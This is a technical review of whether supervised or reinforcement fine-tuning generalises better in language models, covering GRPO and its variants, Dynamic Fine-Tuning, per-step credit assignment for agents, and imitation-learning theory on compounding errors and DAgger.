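# Supervised or Reinforcement Fine-Tuning: Which Generalises Better in Language Models and in the Decision Policies Built on Them

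## What is being compared, and what counts as generalising

A large language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a much narrower set of tasks, to make the model better at something specific, such as solving mathematics problems or using tools to work through a website. There are two main methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to copy example outputs. In reinforcement fine-tuning (RL, short for reinforcement learning), the model produces its own outputs, a scoring procedure marks them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Developers commonly use both, starting with SFT. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes several such recipes.

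Researchers disagree about whether the choice between SFT and RL affects how well a model copes with anything outside its training tasks. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, argue that SFT tends to memorise its training data, while RL learns rules that carry over to unseen variants of the task. Later papers dispute this. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, attribute SFT's poor generalisation to training prompts whose instructions never vary. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, argue that generalisation under SFT depends on the length of training, the data and the strength of the original model. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, object that SFT has usually had far less data to learn from than RL.

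### A language model as a policy

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In Lambert's thermostat example, the situation is the room's temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the policy gives the probability of turning it on at a given temperature, such as 65°F.

A language model is a policy at two levels. At the lower level, the model's action at each step is to emit a single token, which is a word or part of a word. *From r to Q* (2024) describes this as a decision process in which the state is all the text so far and an action only adds one token to the end, so the text and the token fully determine the next state.

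At the upper level the action is a whole turn, such as a search query, a call to a tool or a final reply. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, write an interaction as a sequence of observations and turns, $(o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_T, a_T)$, where $o_0$ is the task, each $a_t$ is a complete output of the model, and each later $o_t$ is what the environment sends back. If $h_t$ is the history up to turn $t$, the probability of the turn is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

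$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t) = \prod_{i} \pi_\theta(a_{t,i} \mid h_t, a_{t,<i})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters and $a_{t,<i}$ for the tokens already written in turn $t$. A tool call of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 therefore has probability 0.36. Any complete interaction has the same probability and the same total reward at both levels, so the two levels describe the same policy.

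The difference is that the environment changes between turns but not between the tokens of one turn. Between turns, a search engine returns its results, or a box slides into a corner where no later move can free it. *SeeUPO* (2026) treats answering one mathematics question, at the level of turns, as a contextual bandit, which is a problem with one situation, one action and one reward. A task with several turns is a full decision process, because each action changes what the policy faces next. The horizon is the number of steps over which a policy acts and its results count. Much of the evidence on SFT and RL comes from tasks with a horizon of one turn, which cannot show whether a policy neglects the effects of its actions on later turns.

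### The two objectives

Let $x$ be a prompt, $y$ an output and $y_t$ its $t$-th token. SFT takes a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of prompts with reference outputs and minimises

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

The supervised fine-tuning loss is the negative sum of the log probabilities that the model gives to each reference output token, given the prompt and the reference tokens before it. A token with a probability of 0.99 adds about 0.01 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6, so the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities influence training most. As Lambert explains, trainers mask the prompt so that the model does not also learn to predict users' questions, and in a conversation with several turns they may include all of the assistant's replies or only the last.

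This is behaviour cloning, the older name for fitting a policy to an expert's recorded actions. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), connects SFT to behaviour cloning because both learn from demonstrations without an explicit reward. Lin and colleagues, for example, worked with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them back. They turned a search program's solutions to small puzzles into 3,981 pairs, each with a position and the program's next move. With the position as the prompt and the move as the output, the SFT loss is the behaviour-cloning loss. This loss does not account for whether a move led to success, so the model learns to copy bad demonstrations as closely as good ones, and the quality of the result depends on the choice of examples.

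RL starts from prompts alone and maximises

$$J_{\text{RL}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the average reward $r$ over the model's possible outputs, each weighted by the model's own probability of producing it. A rollout is one such output, or one complete run of actions. The second term penalises the model for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it was before RL. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets how strong the penalty is. Some developers set $\beta$ to zero, and Lambert lists several reasoning models trained without the penalty. For an agent that acts over many turns, $y$ is the whole interaction, and the reward often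 arrives only at the end.

Rewards can come from a second model that has learned human preferences, but research on reasoning mostly uses verifiable rewards, which a program computes with a fixed check. *Agentic Policy Optimization via Instruction-Policy Co-Evolution* (2025) gives a typical example, a function that returns 1 if the final answer matches the correct one and 0 otherwise. Such a check covers only the final answer, so a lucky guess receives the same reward as sound reasoning.

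The two methods look more alike when their objectives are written as update rules. Leaving the penalty aside, SFT moves the parameters along the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the dataset, and RL moves them along the average of $r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the model's own samples. Both updates raise the log-probability of certain outputs. Jiang and colleagues use this similarity to present SFT as a special case of RL in which the reward is $1/\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ when a sampled output is identical to the reference, and zero otherwise. An equally correct answer in different words gets no reward, and the reward for an exact copy grows as the copy becomes less likely. In practice, RL replaces the raw reward with an advantage, which is how much better an output did than some baseline. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the RL method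 in many of these studies, computes its baseline from other outputs to the same prompt.

### Three differences that usually change together

A study that pits SFT against RL normally changes at least three things at once.

One difference is where the training outputs come from. On-policy training uses outputs sampled from the current model, while off-policy training uses outputs from other sources, such as human writers, a search program or a stronger model. *On-Policy Distillation*, a research post from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares off-policy learning to watching a grandmaster play chess. The moves are excellent, but they occur in positions a novice will rarely reach. The post compares on-policy RL to playing one's own games without a coach.

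SFT and RL also differ in how much feedback they provide per example. With an outcome reward, RL gives a 2,000-token answer a single number and doesn't indicate which step went wrong, just as the chess player without a coach learns only who won. SFT provides a target for every token.

RL and SFT also differ in how they use failures. When a model samples its own answers, some are wrong. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) point out in *RL's Razor* that RL usually gives these a negative weight, which pushes probability away from them, whereas SFT has no such mechanism. To find out whether the use of failures or the source of the outputs mattered for forgetting, they compared four objectives that separate the two. In one of them, 1–0 REINFORCE, the model samples answers and learns only from the correct ones, which amounts to SFT on its own successes. Another, SimPO, raises the probability of a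 correct answer relative to an incorrect one when both come from outside the model. On-policy distillation, which Thinking Machines advocate, is a further combination in which the model writes the output and a stronger model grades each token.

| Method | Source of the outputs | Learns from failures | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Usually outside the model | No | Per token |
| GRPO | The model itself | Yes | Per outcome |
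| 1–0 REINFORCE | The model itself | No | Per outcome |
| SimPO | Outside the model | Yes | Per whole output |
| On-policy distillation | The model itself | Yes | Per token |

So we cannot tell from a result like "RL did better than SFT" which of these properties was responsible. Being on-policy is also a matter of degree. SFT on correct answers that the model sampled before training starts close to on-policy but becomes less so as the model changes, and large RL runs often learn from samples generated by a slightly older version of the model.

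Hou and colleagues note that although their RL and SFT runs used the same list of questions, the RL run generated eight rollouts per question while the SFT run used a single correct one. The RL models of Chu and colleagues had been through SFT first, so their "RL" means SFT followed by RL.

### Kinds of shift

The weakest test of generalisation uses new examples of the same kind as the training data. The dispute is about out-of-distribution tests, where the test data differs from the fine-tuning data in some stated way. Four kinds of difference matter here.

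- **A changed rule.** The task stays the same but the prompt states a different convention. In General Points, a card game in which the player combines four cards to make 24, the jack, queen and king may all count as 10 in training and as 5 in the test. In Sokoban the commands "up" and "down" may become "1" and "2".
- **A harder case.** The rule stands and the problem grows. Lin and colleagues train on a six-by-six Sokoban grid with one box and test on a ten-by-ten grid with two, or deal five cards in place of four.
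- **A new subject.** A model fine-tuned on mathematics answers questions about programming or science. Ren, Wang and colleagues test mathematics, reasoning in other subjects, general abilities such as following instructions, and safety, and report each group apart.
- **A new environment.** An agent acts somewhere it has not trained, for instance by following walking directions through a different city.

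Real tests often mix different kinds of change. Chu and colleagues trained models with face cards counting as 10, then tested them with face cards counting as 11, 12 and 13. This changes the rule, but it also introduces card values higher than any in training. Lin and colleagues class the test as a mixture of a changed rule and a harder case, and a model could fail it for either reason. "Out-of-distribution" also refers only to what lies outside the fine-tuning data. A model tuned on mathematics has already been trained on plenty of science text, so a better science score may partly reflect knowledge it had before tuning.

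### How a model can score well by memorising

In General Points, one answer for the hand J, Q, 2, 2 is 10 + 10 + 2 + 2 = 24 when face cards count as 10. If the jack instead counts as 11 and the queen as 12, that answer is wrong because the hand no longer contains any 10s, but 11 + 12 + 2 ÷ 2 = 24 still works.

Suppose every training prompt contains the same sentence, "J, Q and K count as 10". One policy reads that sentence and applies it, while another ignores it and always counts face cards as 10. The two can give identical outputs with identical probabilities on every training prompt, so they have the same SFT loss and earn the same reward under RL. Neither objective, computed on these prompts, favours the policy that reads the rule. If RL produces that policy more often, the reason must be the path that training takes from the original model. Lin and colleagues devised a test to distinguish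 the two policies. They state a new rule in the prompt but mark the answers by the old one, so a model scores well only if it ignores the new rule.

The example also shows that "memorise" needs a wider meaning than Chu and colleagues give it. In a footnote, they define memorisation as the capacity to produce near-exact copies of training examples. But the policy that ignores the rule may solve thousands of hands it has never seen without copying any training example. The changed-rule tests detect success that depends on repeating training examples or fixed features of them, and that fails when those change. This report uses "memorisation" in that sense from here on, because it is the sense the experiments support.

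### Gaining a skill and keeping old ones

Out-of-distribution scores can differ for two separate reasons. Fine-tuning may teach the model a skill that transfers, such as checking its own work, or it may damage abilities the model already had, which is called forgetting. Ren, Wang and colleagues call these acquisition and retention, and point out that many comparisons of SFT with RL focus on retention.

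Less forgetting can be mistaken for better generalisation. Suppose a model scores 40 on a science test. After SFT on mathematics questions it scores 35, and after RL on the same questions it scores 41. RL is six points ahead, but five of those points come from the drop under SFT and only one from improvement under RL. Without the original score of 40, a reader could not tell how much each contributed. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore plot performance on the new task against performance on unrelated older benchmarks, and count a fall on the older benchmarks as forgetting.

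The starting model also matters. An instruction-tuned model can lose behaviours it recently learned, and its scores after further training reflect both the old and the new fine-tuning. Ren, Wang and colleagues therefore start from models that have only been pre-trained.

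## How group-relative policy optimisation works

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek's paper on its mathematics model, introduced group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO adapts proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used RL method, to use fewer computing resources.

PPO trains a value model alongside the policy to predict, from an unfinished output, the reward that the finished output will earn. It computes each token's advantage from the gap between these predictions and the actual reward. The value model is usually about as large as the policy, so it adds a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train, because its predictions have to be accurate at every token but the reward normally arrives only at the last one. GRPO drops the value model and instead samples several outputs for the same prompt, using their average reward as the baseline.

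### One update, step by step

Suppose the prompt is a General Points hand and the model writes eight rollouts. A program gives each one a reward of 1 if its equation is legal and makes 24, and 0 otherwise. GRPO turns each reward $r_i$ into an advantage by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

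If two of the eight are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. (Code that uses the sample standard deviation, dividing by seven instead of eight, gives +1.62 and −0.54.) If none or all of the eight are correct, every reward equals the mean, so the prompt gives no signal in that round.

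Every token of a rollout takes on the rollout's advantage. For token $t$ of rollout $i$, the trainer computes the term

$$m_{i,t} = \min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\Big)$$

It averages these terms within each rollout and then across the group, and adjusts the parameters to increase, on average over the prompts,

$$\frac{\bar{m}_1+\dots+\bar{m}_G}{G}-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \bar{m}_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t} m_{i,t}$$

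Here $G$ is the group size, $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in rollout $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the current parameters divided by its probability when the model sampled it. GRPO takes the clip from PPO. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, if a token's probability was 0.50 when sampled, the objective doesn't improve further once that probability rises above 0.60 in a correct rollout or falls below 0.40 in a wrong one. The clip limits how far several updates on the same batch can move the policy. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per batch, when every ratio is still 1, so the clip had no effect.

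PPO systems for language models usually subtract the KL penalty from the reward at each token, whereas GRPO puts it in the loss and so keeps it out of the advantages. *DAPO* (2025), a report from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops the penalty because a model can move far from its starting point as it learns long chains of thought. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) gives a different reason for dropping it. The penalty kept the policy near the outputs on which a learned reward model was accurate, but a fixed check of the answer does not become less accurate as the policy moves away from them.

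### Which prompts count most

How much a prompt contributes depends on how evenly its rollouts split. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove this for right-or-wrong rewards. Leaving aside the clip, the KL penalty and differences in length, the update from a prompt with $k$ correct rollouts out of $G$ is

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

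where $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ are the average gradients of the log-probability over the correct and the wrong rollouts. The bracket sets the direction of the update, and $\sigma$, which is the standard deviation of the rewards, scales it.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposes a variant called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right") that subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation $\sigma$, so the update scales with $\sigma^2$.

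| Correct out of 8 | GRPO advantage, correct rollout | GRPO advantage, wrong rollout | Update scale, GRPO | Update scale, Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

Dr. GRPO removes the division to avoid what the paper calls a difficulty bias, the extra weight that GRPO gives to very easy and very hard questions. The weight is extra only relative to Dr. GRPO: the update for a prompt with one success in eight rollouts has 66% of the scale of an evenly split prompt's under GRPO, and 44% under Dr. GRPO. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL training, describes very easy and very hard prompts as getting larger advantages than evenly split ones, but this is true only of the rarer outcome. Under GRPO, a lone correct rollout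 in eight gets +2.65, while the seven wrong ones get −0.38 each.

Bay and Yearick also simulated training on 6,000 prompts with groups of eight. The hardest quarter reached an average success rate of 99% under GRPO and 88% under Dr. GRPO, so the extra weight can be useful. But each simulated prompt had its own single parameter, so learning one could not help or harm another. Bay and Yearick leave open whether extra weight on hard prompts improves generalisation beyond the trained range of difficulty. Other variants use different divisors, such as the pass rate in one designed for a business simulation.

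Groups with no signal are common. If the model solves a prompt with probability $p$, a group of $G$ rollouts is all right or all wrong, and so gives no signal, with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For a prompt that the model solves 5% of the time, this probability is 66% with eight rollouts. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates for the model Llama-3.1-8B, and found that 44% of groups of eight would give no signal, as would 17% of groups of 64.

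### The length bias, and the changes in DAPO

The factor $1/|y_i|$ in the objective averages over the tokens of each answer, so each token of a wrong answer is penalised less as the answer gets longer. If two wrong rollouts both have an advantage of −0.58, but one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000, each token of the longer one gets a tenth of the penalty that each token of the shorter one gets. Correct rollouts are scaled in the same way, so tokens in short correct answers are reinforced more strongly. Training therefore favours shorter answers among correct rollouts and longer answers among wrong ones.

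This length bias matters because researchers have often taken longer outputs during RL as a sign that the model is learning to reason. Dr. GRPO removes the bias by dividing by a constant, such as the maximum output length, instead of each output's own length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. Under GRPO, outputs kept growing after the gains in reward had slowed. Under Dr. GRPO, they grew less, and wrong answers were much shorter. All five open-source PPO implementations that the paper examined also divided by output length, so using PPO does not avoid the problem in practice.

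Output length is also tied to learning from wrong answers. *RL in Name Only* (2025) compares two forms of repeated SFT on filtered outputs and reports longer outputs when training includes wrong answers as well as correct ones. The effect on accuracy is less clear. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) repeats an experiment on correct and wrong samples with the corrected version of GRPO and finds the same performance trends.

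DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimisation) makes several changes at once:

- **Dynamic sampling.** The trainer discards groups that are all right or all wrong and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones.
- **Token-level loss.** The trainer averages over all the tokens in a group together, so a token has the same weight in a short rollout as in a long one.
- **A higher upper clip.** With the usual limit of 0.2, a token at a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 has room to approach certainty. In early runs the rollouts for some prompts became nearly identical. DAPO raises the upper limit to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2.
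- **Gentler treatment of cut-off outputs.** A rollout that hits the length limit may contain sound reasoning, so DAPO replaces the flat punishment with one that grows as the output nears the limit.

Qwen2.5-32B scored 30% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, after training with plain GRPO, and 50% with the full set of changes. Dynamic sampling gave the largest single gain, from 42% to 50%. But *DAPO* added the changes cumulatively, so the size of each gain may depend on the order. The model was also trained and tested on mathematics, so the scores show how well it learned that subject but not whether the learning carries over to another.

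### One score for every token

Every token in a rollout shares the same advantage, so late results affect early choices. If the model loses a game of Sokoban because it pushed a box into a corner on turn 3, the final reward of 0 makes that push less likely, even if the game went on for another thirty turns.

The same penalty applies to every sensible move in the game. These errors average out only over many rollouts, because good moves turn up more often in games that the model wins. *DeepSeekMath* tried a finer signal, in which a learned model scores each step of a solution and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from that token onward. This did better than a single score per answer, but it requires a model that can judge individual steps.

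In *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the shared score explains why RL teaches models to correct themselves and SFT does not. They divide a model's work into writing a solution and deciding whether to accept it or try again. The advantage multiplies both parts equally, whereas SFT and the KL penalty add up over tokens, so a solution of several hundred tokens outweighs a short decision. The argument seems incomplete, because the RL gradient is also a sum over tokens and most of its terms also come from the solution. Their arithmetic experiments are more informative. In these, RL generalised better mainly because it improved the model's decisions about when to retry, not its first solutions.

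*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces GiGPO, a method for comparing an agent's individual steps without a value model. Like GRPO, GiGPO runs a group of attempts from the same starting point. It then looks for situations that occurred more than once, such as the same page of search results, and gives each action the agent took there a discounted return, meaning the later reward reduced for every step of delay. An action's step advantage is its return relative to the others from the same situation. GiGPO adds this to the ordinary advantage of the whole attempt.

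In their example from WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent opens the wrong item from a results page, goes back, opens the right one and succeeds. In another attempt, it clicks "next page" from the same results and fails. Suppose each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.95, and the purchase comes one step after opening the right item and three steps after opening the wrong one. The returns are then 0.95 for the right item, 0.86 for the wrong item and 0 for "next page". Subtracting the mean gives step advantages of about +0.35, +0.25 and −0.60. These rank the three actions correctly, although opening the wrong item still gets a positive advantage because that attempt later succeeded.

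With a 7-billion-parameter model, GiGPO raised success over GRPO from 77.6% to 90.8% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and from 66.1% to 72.8% on WebShop. Its extra calculations took about half a second of each six-minute training round. These results show better learning in the environments where the agents trained, but they do not measure transfer to new ones. GiGPO also depends on situations repeating exactly, and it reduces to GRPO when none do.

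### Supervised fine-tuning as a policy gradient

The view of SFT as a special case of RL, which Jiang and colleagues set out, suggests a way to change SFT. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, start from the SFT gradient for a reference answer $y^\star$ and rewrite it as an average over the model's own samples:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^\star \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^\star]}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

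The average weights each output by its probability, which cancels the fraction's denominator and leaves only the reference. The fraction takes the place of the reward in RL, so a reference with a probability of 0.5 has an implicit reward of 2, and one with a probability of 0.001 has a reward of 1,000. Wu and colleagues argue that such large rewards make training unstable and cause the model to overfit unlikely examples.

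The figure of 1,000 exaggerates the effect, because a model sampling its own answers would produce that reference only once in 1,000 tries. What does remain is the strong pull of the SFT loss towards tokens that the model finds unlikely. Their correction, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the token's own probability:

$$L_{\text{DFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^\star)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{sg}\big(\pi_\theta(y^\star_t\mid x,y^\star_{<t})\big)\log\pi_\theta(y^\star_t\mid x,y^\star_{<t})\Big]$$

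The symbol $\mathrm{sg}$ means that the optimiser treats the factor as a constant. A language model computes a raw score for every possible token and then converts the scores to probabilities. If the reference token has probability $p$, SFT pushes its score up with strength $1-p$ and DFT with strength $p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.01$, the strength is 0.99 for SFT and about 0.01 for DFT. At $p = 0.5$, it is 0.5 for SFT and 0.25 for DFT. In the large-group limit of Bay and Yearick's simple model, Dr. GRPO's update depends on the same expression, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is now the model's success rate on a prompt. DFT therefore puts little weight on tokens the model almost never produces, and Dr. GRPO puts little weight on prompts it almost never solves.

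Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions and averaged each model's scores over five benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average rose from 15.9 to 18.0 with SFT and to 31.6 with DFT. Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 1.0 to 6.3 with SFT and to 11.0 with DFT. On some of the harder tests, SFT lowered the score while DFT raised it. DFT also did better than SFT on most tests of programming and of mathematics with images.

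Part of DFT's gain on the Qwen models may come from recovering ability that the chat template (the fixed text that marks who is speaking) had suppressed. Wu and colleagues used a template throughout. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* tested the same untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on essentially the same five benchmarks, where the model averaged 33.1 without a template and 24.2 with its own. The two papers sampled answers differently, so their scores are not directly comparable, and the explanation does not obviously cover the gains on Llama.

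In a further test, DFT trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on correct answers the model had produced before training. The model then averaged 35.4, against 32.0 with GRPO using four rollouts per prompt and 24.0 with ordinary SFT on the same kind of filtered answers. DFT used no wrong answers, so learning from failures was not necessary for a good score in this setting.

DFT did worse than SFT where the model had to learn new facts. On Natural Questions, a set of factual queries, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. The model assigns a low probability to a fact it does not know, so DFT gives that fact almost no weight. GRPO similarly learns nothing from a prompt that the model always gets wrong. *Bridging SFT and RL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines SFT with RL. It uses SFT on a stronger model's solution when every rollout fails, RL when the results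 are mixed, and neither when every rollout succeeds.

### Which parts could affect generalisation

Dropping the value model saves computation. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the output leaves the average gradient unchanged and affects only its noise. In Feng and colleagues' trials on ALFWorld, GRPO was well ahead of PPO with a small model (72.8% against 54.4%) and slightly behind with a larger one (77.6% against 80.4%), which gives no reason to expect either to generalise better. Dynamic sampling also mostly saves computation, since the groups it removes had no gradient from the reward.

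Two more plausible causes are the source of the outputs and the use of failures, which Shenfeld and colleagues separated in their tests of forgetting. On two benchmarks in *DeepSeekMath*, SFT on correct answers from the current model overtook SFT on answers from the starting model, and GRPO did better than both. Sampling in groups also exposes the model to several solutions to each problem, and Hou and colleagues found that SFT generalised about as well as RL once it had as many rollouts. The KL penalty could matter by keeping the model near its original abilities, and the shared outcome score could matter in tasks where actions have delayed effects.

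*DeepSeekMath* also reports that after RL, the most common of the model's $K$ answers to a question was correct more often, but the chance that at least one of the $K$ was correct did not rise. GRPO seems to have made correct answers more frequent without adding many that the model could not already find. If that is typical, a model's performance on a new task after GRPO depends heavily on what it could do before.

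## Theory: copying errors and delayed consequences

A policy can end up in unfamiliar situations even when the task stays the same. If a model that learned Sokoban by copying a search program makes one move the program would not have made, the next position may resemble nothing in the training data, which makes a second mistake more likely. Researchers in imitation learning, which trains policies on an expert's recorded actions, studied this problem long before the current debate about language models. Their results are the main theoretical reason to expect SFT to do worse than RL on long tasks, although later papers show that this reason holds only under certain conditions.

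### How copying errors compound

Take a task of $T$ steps in which each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. Let $J(\pi)$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ earns on average, and let $\pi_E$ be the expert. In the situations that the expert reaches, the learner picks a different action with an average probability of $\epsilon$ per step. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the learner's loss can grow with the square of the horizon:

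$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) \le T^2\epsilon$$

Until its first mistake, the learner acts exactly as the expert would, so it stays in the situations where $\epsilon$ describes its error rate. The chance of at least one mistake in the whole run is therefore at most $T\epsilon$. After a mistake, the training data may contain nothing useful about what to do, and in the worst case the learner receives no further reward, a loss of at most $T$. Multiplying this loss by the chance of a mistake bounds the expected loss at $T^2\epsilon$.

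With an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, the chance of a mistake is at most 0.1 and a mistake adds at most 100 to the total loss, so the expected added loss is at most 10. If mistakes did not affect later steps, the same error rate would add only 0.1.

The learner loses the full 10 only if all its mistakes come at the first step, where it goes wrong in one run out of ten and never recovers. If the mistakes are spread evenly over the steps, the same argument gives a loss of about 5, because fewer steps remain after a late mistake. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) also cites an example from sequence prediction in which a wrong symbol makes the next one wrong too, unless a second error cancels the first. The formula for that example gives 4.7 expected mistakes in 100 symbols at this error rate, so quadratic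 growth does not require one catastrophic step.

The bound stops being informative for very long outputs. At the same error rate over 2,000 steps, it is 4,000, twice the total reward available.

### Asking the expert about the learner's own mistakes

The obvious remedy is to collect examples from the situations that the learner actually reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell turned this into an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation):

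1. Train a policy on the expert's recorded runs.
2. Run that policy and record every situation it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, retrain on all of it, and return to step 2.

In early rounds, the trainer may let the expert choose some of the actions, because a poor policy gets into situations that better versions will never reach. After several rounds, the trainer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

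Suppose the learner disagrees with the expert at rate $\epsilon$ in the situations the learner itself reaches. Ross and colleagues prove that its loss is then at most $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If $u$ is 1, the bound in the example falls from 10 to 0.1. The full guarantee for DAgger adds a constant and requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$.

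The comparison between 10 and 0.1 overstates DAgger's advantage for two reasons. First, an error rate of 0.001 is harder to reach in the learner's own situations, which are more varied than the expert's. Second, $u$ depends on whether the expert could recover from the learner's mistake. A driver can steer a drifting car back into its lane, so a small steering error does little harm. But a Sokoban player cannot free a box from a corner, so $u$ can be as large as $T$, which brings the bound back to 10.

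DAgger is supervised learning and uses no reward. Its copying loss is the same kind as in SFT, but it trains on situations that the learner produced. So if RL does better than SFT because the model practises on its own mistakes, some of that benefit should be available without RL. On-policy distillation, in which a teacher grades the student's own tokens, applies much the same idea to language models. In *SRPO*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) use no separate teacher. Their model writes short notes on what went wrong in a finished attempt, makes new attempts without seeing the notes, and then scores every token of those attempts with the notes in its prompt. They report better results than distillation from a 72-billion-parameter teacher.

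It is less clear how well the argument about recovery applies to text. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, point out that learning to recover from mistakes requires some way of going back, and a language model cannot delete a token it has written. But it can write that an earlier step was wrong and try again, and an agent can often reverse an action, for example by returning to the previous web page. Flawless demonstrations give a model no practice at either.

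### What a wrong action costs

The quantity $u$ is a worst case. An exact account needs the cost of each action separately. Let $V^E(s)$ be the reward that the expert would earn from situation $s$ to the end of the task. Let $Q^E(s,a)$ be the reward from taking action $a$ in that situation and then letting the expert finish. The performance difference lemma states that

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{s_t,a_t\sim\pi}\big[V^E(s_t) - Q^E(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

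The learner's total loss relative to the expert is the sum of the losses that each of its actions would cause if the expert took over straight afterwards. The proof uses a series of runs in which the learner chooses the first $t$ actions and the expert chooses the rest. Raising $t$ by one changes who chooses a single action, and the bracketed term is the effect of that change. Adding these effects from $t = 0$, where the expert chooses every action, to $t = T$, where the learner does, gives the difference between the two policies.

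Unlike the lemma, the SFT loss averages over the expert's situations instead of the learner's, and it contains neither $V^E$ nor $Q^E$, so a wrong action adds the same amount to the loss whether it is harmless or ruins the run.

In a small example, an expert makes 20 separate choices, one worth 100 and the other 19 worth 1 each, and gets them all right for a total of 119. Policy A misses only the large choice, and policy B misses three small ones. To calculate the SFT loss, assume each policy gives the expert's action a 0.99 probability where it copies correctly and 0.01 where it does not.

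| Policy | Choices copied | Reward | SFT loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, misses the large choice | 95% | 19 | 4.8 |
| B, misses three small choices | 85% | 116 | 14.0 |

Policy A scores better than Policy B on both measures of copying but earns only about a sixth as much. The lemma ranks the two policies correctly. The choices do not affect one another, so each mistake reduces the total earned by exactly the value of that choice, and the losses are 100 for A and 3 for B.

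A policy that copies all 20 choices has the lowest possible SFT loss and earns the full 119, so policy A is not the optimum of SFT. The missing weights matter only when the learner has too few examples, too little capacity or too little information to avoid every mistake. SFT then does not favour mistakes that lose little reward over those that lose a lot.

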